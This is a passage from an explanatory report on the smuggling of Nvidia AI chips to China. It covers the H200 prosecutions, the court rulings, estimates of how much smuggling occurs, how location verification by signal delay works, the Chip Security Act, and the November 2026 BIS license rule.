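On December 8, 2025, the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Under the plan, the US government would receive 25 percent of the revenue. Ganjei had just told reporters that the country that controls these chips "will dominate AI", and his office's announcement called their export to China "strictly prohibited". The chips could legally be exported there with a license, although BIS would almost certainly have refused one.

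The announcement covered only part of Hsu's order, because 55 percent of his chips were H100s. It is more relevant to Gong and Yuan, because the New Jersey goods included 91 H200 baseboards, enough for 728 chips.

Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis defended the prosecution in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. She said the Justice Department had to enforce the law as it stood at the time, and that even supporters of some sales to China should want smugglers prosecuted, since nobody can monitor where black-market chips end up.

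### Judge Hoyt's order and reversal

Lawyers for one of the two remaining defendants argued that more information about Trump's deliberations with Nvidia and China might prove their client's innocence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Prosecutors answered that nobody had licensed these exports at the time of the alleged scheme. Fox says neither Yuan, his company nor the known co-conspirators had a license or had applied for one.

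In early June 2026, Kenneth Hoyt, the judge in Houston, sided with the defense. Prosecutors must give defendants favorable evidence held by the "prosecution team", which normally means the prosecutors and the agencies that investigated the case. Hoyt treated the president as part of that team. He told prosecutors to look for any presidential policy, "published or unpublished", that affected enforcement of the laws in the case. He indicated that he would dismiss the charges if they did not produce the material.

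The defense had relied on Trump's unusually tight control of the Justice Department, but Hoyt's ruling went further, with reasoning that would apply to any president. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the department, told Bloomberg Tax that the administration had "somewhat brought this upon themselves" by directing prosecutors so publicly.

Prosecutors argued that the communications were privileged and asked Hoyt to reconsider. Late on June 15, the day the trial had been due to begin, he reversed his decision in one paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that he found the department had met its obligations without producing the nonpublic White House records.

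### What a later change of policy can affect

The policy change almost certainly does not affect whether the alleged exports were illegal. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), after prosecutors accused a company of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia during an arms embargo that the president later lifted. The court held that lifting the embargo did not prevent prosecution for sales made while it was in force. The Houston defendants have a weaker argument because BIS never lifted the license requirement for the H200. In January 2026 it only became more willing to consider applications.

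Hoyt's demand for unpublished White House files was hard to justify, and he was probably right to withdraw it. Even if the files showed that Trump had privately decided by May 2025 to allow H200 sales, exporters would still have needed a license, which Yuan and Gong did not have. Nor could a private decision have affected their intent, which depends on what they believed when they acted. A public statement that they had read before the shipments might support a claim that they thought the sales were legal, but the defense could find that statement without White House records.

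Jurors may still be reluctant to convict a man for helping to send China a product that the president has since agreed to sell there, even though prosecutors don't have to prove that the chips would have harmed national security. Prosecutors could ask Hoyt to exclude evidence of the later policy as irrelevant. If he admits it, Cannon suggested, they could call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that the president's comments did not change the rules in force at the time.

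The policy could also affect sentences. The federal guideline for export offenses lets judges consider how much a violation threatened US security. Hsu's lawyers could argue that the government no longer regards the H200 as a security threat. Prosecutors could reply that the government was willing to allow sales to vetted customers under conditions, and that Hsu hid who his customers were.

### Where the case and the H200 policy stand

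Hsu was due to be sentenced on February 18, 2026. He faces up to ten years in prison for smuggling and, according to his plea agreement, could lose his citizenship and be deported. The Wire China's article of March 1 mentions his plea but no sentence, and it is unclear whether he has been sentenced. Courts often wait to sentence a cooperating defendant until he has testified, so the delay in the other men's trial may have delayed his sentencing too.

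Gong and Yuan were in custody when the department announced the charges. Hoyt postponed their case in June 2026 without setting a new trial date, and there has been no public report of a verdict, plea or dismissal since. The allegations against them remain unproven.

Legal H200 sales have also moved slowly. Chinese regulators reportedly planned to make buyers explain why domestic chips would not meet their needs. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was starting up H200 production for customers in China, according to a photo caption in Gerut's article. But in mid-June, Bloomberg Tax described the policy, including the 25 percent share, as still subject to negotiation with Xi Jinping. BIS can license H200 exports to China under its January rule, but it is unclear how many it has approved or how many chips have arrived.

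## What the cases show about enforcement and chip tracking

The best-known sums in the three 2025 cases run from under $4 million to $160 million, but they measure different things.

| Case | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| California | $28.5 million | One invoice from 2023; prosecutors have announced no total |
| Florida | $3.89 million | Money wired from China |
| Texas, Hsu | $160 million | Goods exported or attempted, including chips Hsu never received |
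| Texas, Hsu | About $50 million | Prosecutors' estimate of the goods that got through |
| Texas, Hsu | More than $50 million | Money wired from China |
| Texas, whole operation | More than $50 million | Hardware and cash that agents seized |

Adding these figures would count some of the same trade twice, because the money wired to Hsu paid for part of the $160 million in goods. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) makes a similar mistake in totaling four cases from Florida, Texas, New York and California. Its figure of roughly $974 million "in diverted chips and servers" includes the Florida wire transfers and all of Hsu's $160 million in goods, though some $110 million worth of those goods never reached China.

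The number of chips is a better measure. Prosecutors estimate that about 2,200 were successfully smuggled in Hsu's scheme. If the allegations in the other two cases are true, another 400 A100s reached China from Florida and perhaps a few hundred H100s from California, for a total of roughly 3,000 chips.

Two later cases are much larger. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Dennis reports that they allegedly sold servers of that value to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent $510 million worth on to China. One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, which AsiaOne reports include conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while the third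 defendant, Steven Chang, remains at large, according to EconoTimes. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. In the other case, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on October 1. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official who said Lui allegedly sold servers to the Chinese government.

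### How much smuggling the cases represent

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is very wide because smugglers keep their sales secret and the estimate relies on open sources, such as news reports of individual deals.

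The roughly 3,000 chips in the 2025 cases would be about 2 percent of the median estimate but 30 percent of the lowest one. The comparison is loose because the cases cover several years and the estimate covers one. Still, the Super Micro allegations make the lowest estimate look too low. At $40,000 to $60,000 per GPU, including a share of the server, $510 million would buy about 8,500 to 13,000 GPUs. If the allegations are true, a single group moved about as many chips as the study's lowest estimate for all smuggling in a year.

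### How investigators caught the schemes

In all three 2025 cases, investigators intervened only after chips had allegedly left the country. ALX had sent at least 20 shipments before customs officers checked one in December 2024, and agents didn't search its office for another seven months. In Florida, agents stopped the third and fourth exports but not the first two. Hsu's first order left three months before BIS stopped a shipment in Atlanta. Agents received information about the New Jersey goods, and an informant helped them follow the 85 A100s.

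None of the cases began with a license review, because nobody had applied for a license. BIS depends on customs checks, informants and visits to foreign customers, but it posts only about a dozen export control officers abroad to make those visits. Grunewald and Fist found that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes the main transit countries in the California and Florida cases. These officers also check on many goods other than chips.

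Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. Lui alone allegedly smuggled servers worth more than either sum. More officers would probably help, since a visit to one address in Singapore was enough to show that ALX's declared customer wasn't there.

But an inspection visit can also fail to detect smuggling. According to the Super Micro indictment, Sun helped set up nonworking "dummy" servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. EconoTimes reports that he and others allegedly used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels could easily miss such a substitution.

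### Trackers hidden in shipments

American agents also hide tracking devices in some shipments they suspect smugglers will divert. The Citizen's article on the ALX text message describes trackers in server packaging and sometimes inside the servers. The trackers have their own power and transmitters, so agents can follow a crate through a forwarder's warehouse while the GPUs inside are switched off.

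A tracker can give prosecutors direct evidence that a shipment declared for Malaysia went to China. But agents have to know which shipment to suspect and get access to it before it leaves. The message telling Yang to check the Quanta servers suggests that smugglers also look for trackers. Hidden trackers are useful for building a case against a known suspect, but they can't monitor every chip Nvidia sells.

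### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification uses the chip itself. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the result. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an old answer and replay it. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

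maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal had to travel there and back. Slow networks and the time needed to sign the reply make a chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler can also add delay, but can't shorten the travel time to make the chip seem closer.

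Suppose an exporter declares that an H100 is in Singapore, but it is running in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A signal through fiber needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip, and more in practice because cables don't run straight. Even over a radio link at the full speed of light, the round trip would take about 17 milliseconds, so the chip cannot respond to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds.

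The smuggler could put a computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place, but that computer would not have the chip's secret key. The method therefore depends on nobody extracting the key from the hardware.

A congested network can also delay a reply, so a late reply does not prove that the chip is in China. A second server can help. If the chip answers a server in Taipei within 15 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometers of Taipei and can't be in Singapore, which is more than 3,000 kilometers away. The method is too coarse to show which side of a border a chip is on when it is near one, but this doesn't matter much for Singapore and Malaysia, which are far from China.

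### What a location check would have done in 2025

A boxed GPU has no power, so it cannot respond to a location check. Such a check would not have stopped the crates in Atlanta or New Jersey, or shown that a pallet in Singapore was about to leave for Hong Kong. It could have helped once someone installed the chips, or if the seller noticed that the chips had never responded.

Hsu paid Lenovo the deposit on his $55.6 million order more than seven weeks after his first baseboards had left the country. If Lenovo had set a deadline for installing new chips and required them to report from their declared location within 30 days of installation, missing reports might have given it reason to refuse that order. ALX made repeated purchases, so its supplier would have had a similar opportunity.

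Chips may also fail to respond to location checks for innocent reasons. A buyer may keep spare servers in storage, wait months for electrical power, or run a data center without an internet connection for security. Sellers would need to ask about unresponsive chips and check some in person, so location verification would still require inspectors. It would make their work easier, because a dummy server with a real server's sticker cannot sign a message with the real server's GPU keys.

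The method would probably have helped least in the Florida case, where the chips that allegedly reached China were A100s. Nvidia made signed identity checks standard in its data-center GPUs starting with the H100.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department six months to require location verification on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). It allows a year after enactment and requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

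Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company attestations as alternatives to a signal from the chip, and Rehman notes that the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. The choice matters because an attestation is a company's promise about where the chips are, and the 2025 defendants allegedly made false promises of that kind. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, which would let a buyer prepare. The alleged dummy servers suggest that her concern is justified.

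The committee's text has another gap because it applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Hsu and Janford bought their chips in what looked like domestic sales, so a seller that put the mechanism only on its declared exports could have sent them chips without it. Nvidia could avoid this by putting the same software or firmware on every data-center GPU, including those it sells in the United States.

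The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but its chances had improved. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills. One is the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another, since Newsroom America described it in November as one of three chip-security bills under consideration. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but negotiators can still change its contents.

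### Nvidia's position

Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that any built-in means of remote control would give hackers and hostile governments something to attack. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access that researchers found to be flawed. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to worry, since foreign customers may not want hardware that sends information to the US government. Days before the post, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in one of its chips.

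Supporters of the bill respond that locating a chip doesn't require the power to switch it off. A signed reply reveals which chip answered and how quickly, and nothing about the customer's data. Reber's argument is convincing against a kill switch but much weaker against a location check. A location check still carries some risk, because any mandatory software can have flaws and a database of where the world's AI chips are would attract spies.

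The industry has also questioned whether the technology would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

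Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence product supports Foster. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that the company had developed and deployed it as a technology that helps detect smuggling. Nvidia has presented it as an optional service that data-center operators install themselves. Honest operators can use it to show where their GPUs are, but a smuggler's customer has no reason to install it. It would help detect more smuggling if sellers required buyers to install it.

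Huang gave the statement at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, two days after House lawmakers had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Scott (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This contrasts sharply with Nvidia's claim in 2025 that smuggling was "a nonstarter". Huang said that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

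Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia's inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look at some of the boxes in its data centers. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and promised further investigation. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee has authorized a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

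### The November 2026 license rule

The Commerce Department has changed the rules for the route through Southeast Asia. On November 16, 2026, it filed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), some shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period.

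Most of the rule concerns remote use of chips, which location checks cannot detect. A Chinese company can rent time on GPUs in a Malaysian data center without the chips ever leaving Malaysia. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies based in China and certain other countries.

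The license requirement for the five countries would have affected the California and Florida schemes most, since both allegedly shipped chips through Southeast Asia. An exporter on those routes would now have to name a customer to BIS before shipping, and BIS might reject an application naming a Singapore company that did not exist at its stated address. ALX would still have needed no license to ship to its declared customers in Japan.

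The rule could also make prosecution easier. To convict Geng and Yang of illegal exports, prosecutors must connect ALX's shipments to China. Under the new rule, sending H100s to a Malaysian company without a license is illegal even if the chips stay in Malaysia. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the exporter acted willfully, but they would not need to trace the chips beyond Kuala Lumpur.

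The rule would have had less effect in the Texas case. Hsu's first order did pass through Singapore, but a smuggler who hides what is in a crate won't apply for a license to send it. Later shipping papers named Canada, Germany or Taiwan, none of which is on the new list.

Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The rule gives governments in the region a reason to cooperate, since the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion or stop chip exports to individual companies there.

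Smugglers will probably try to exploit the exemption for American companies. All three 2025 schemes used American firms to buy chips, and a smuggler could claim that the recipient in Malaysia belongs to one. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a related CBS News finding that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. BIS will have to check who owns the buyer and where the chips go, with much the same small staff abroad.
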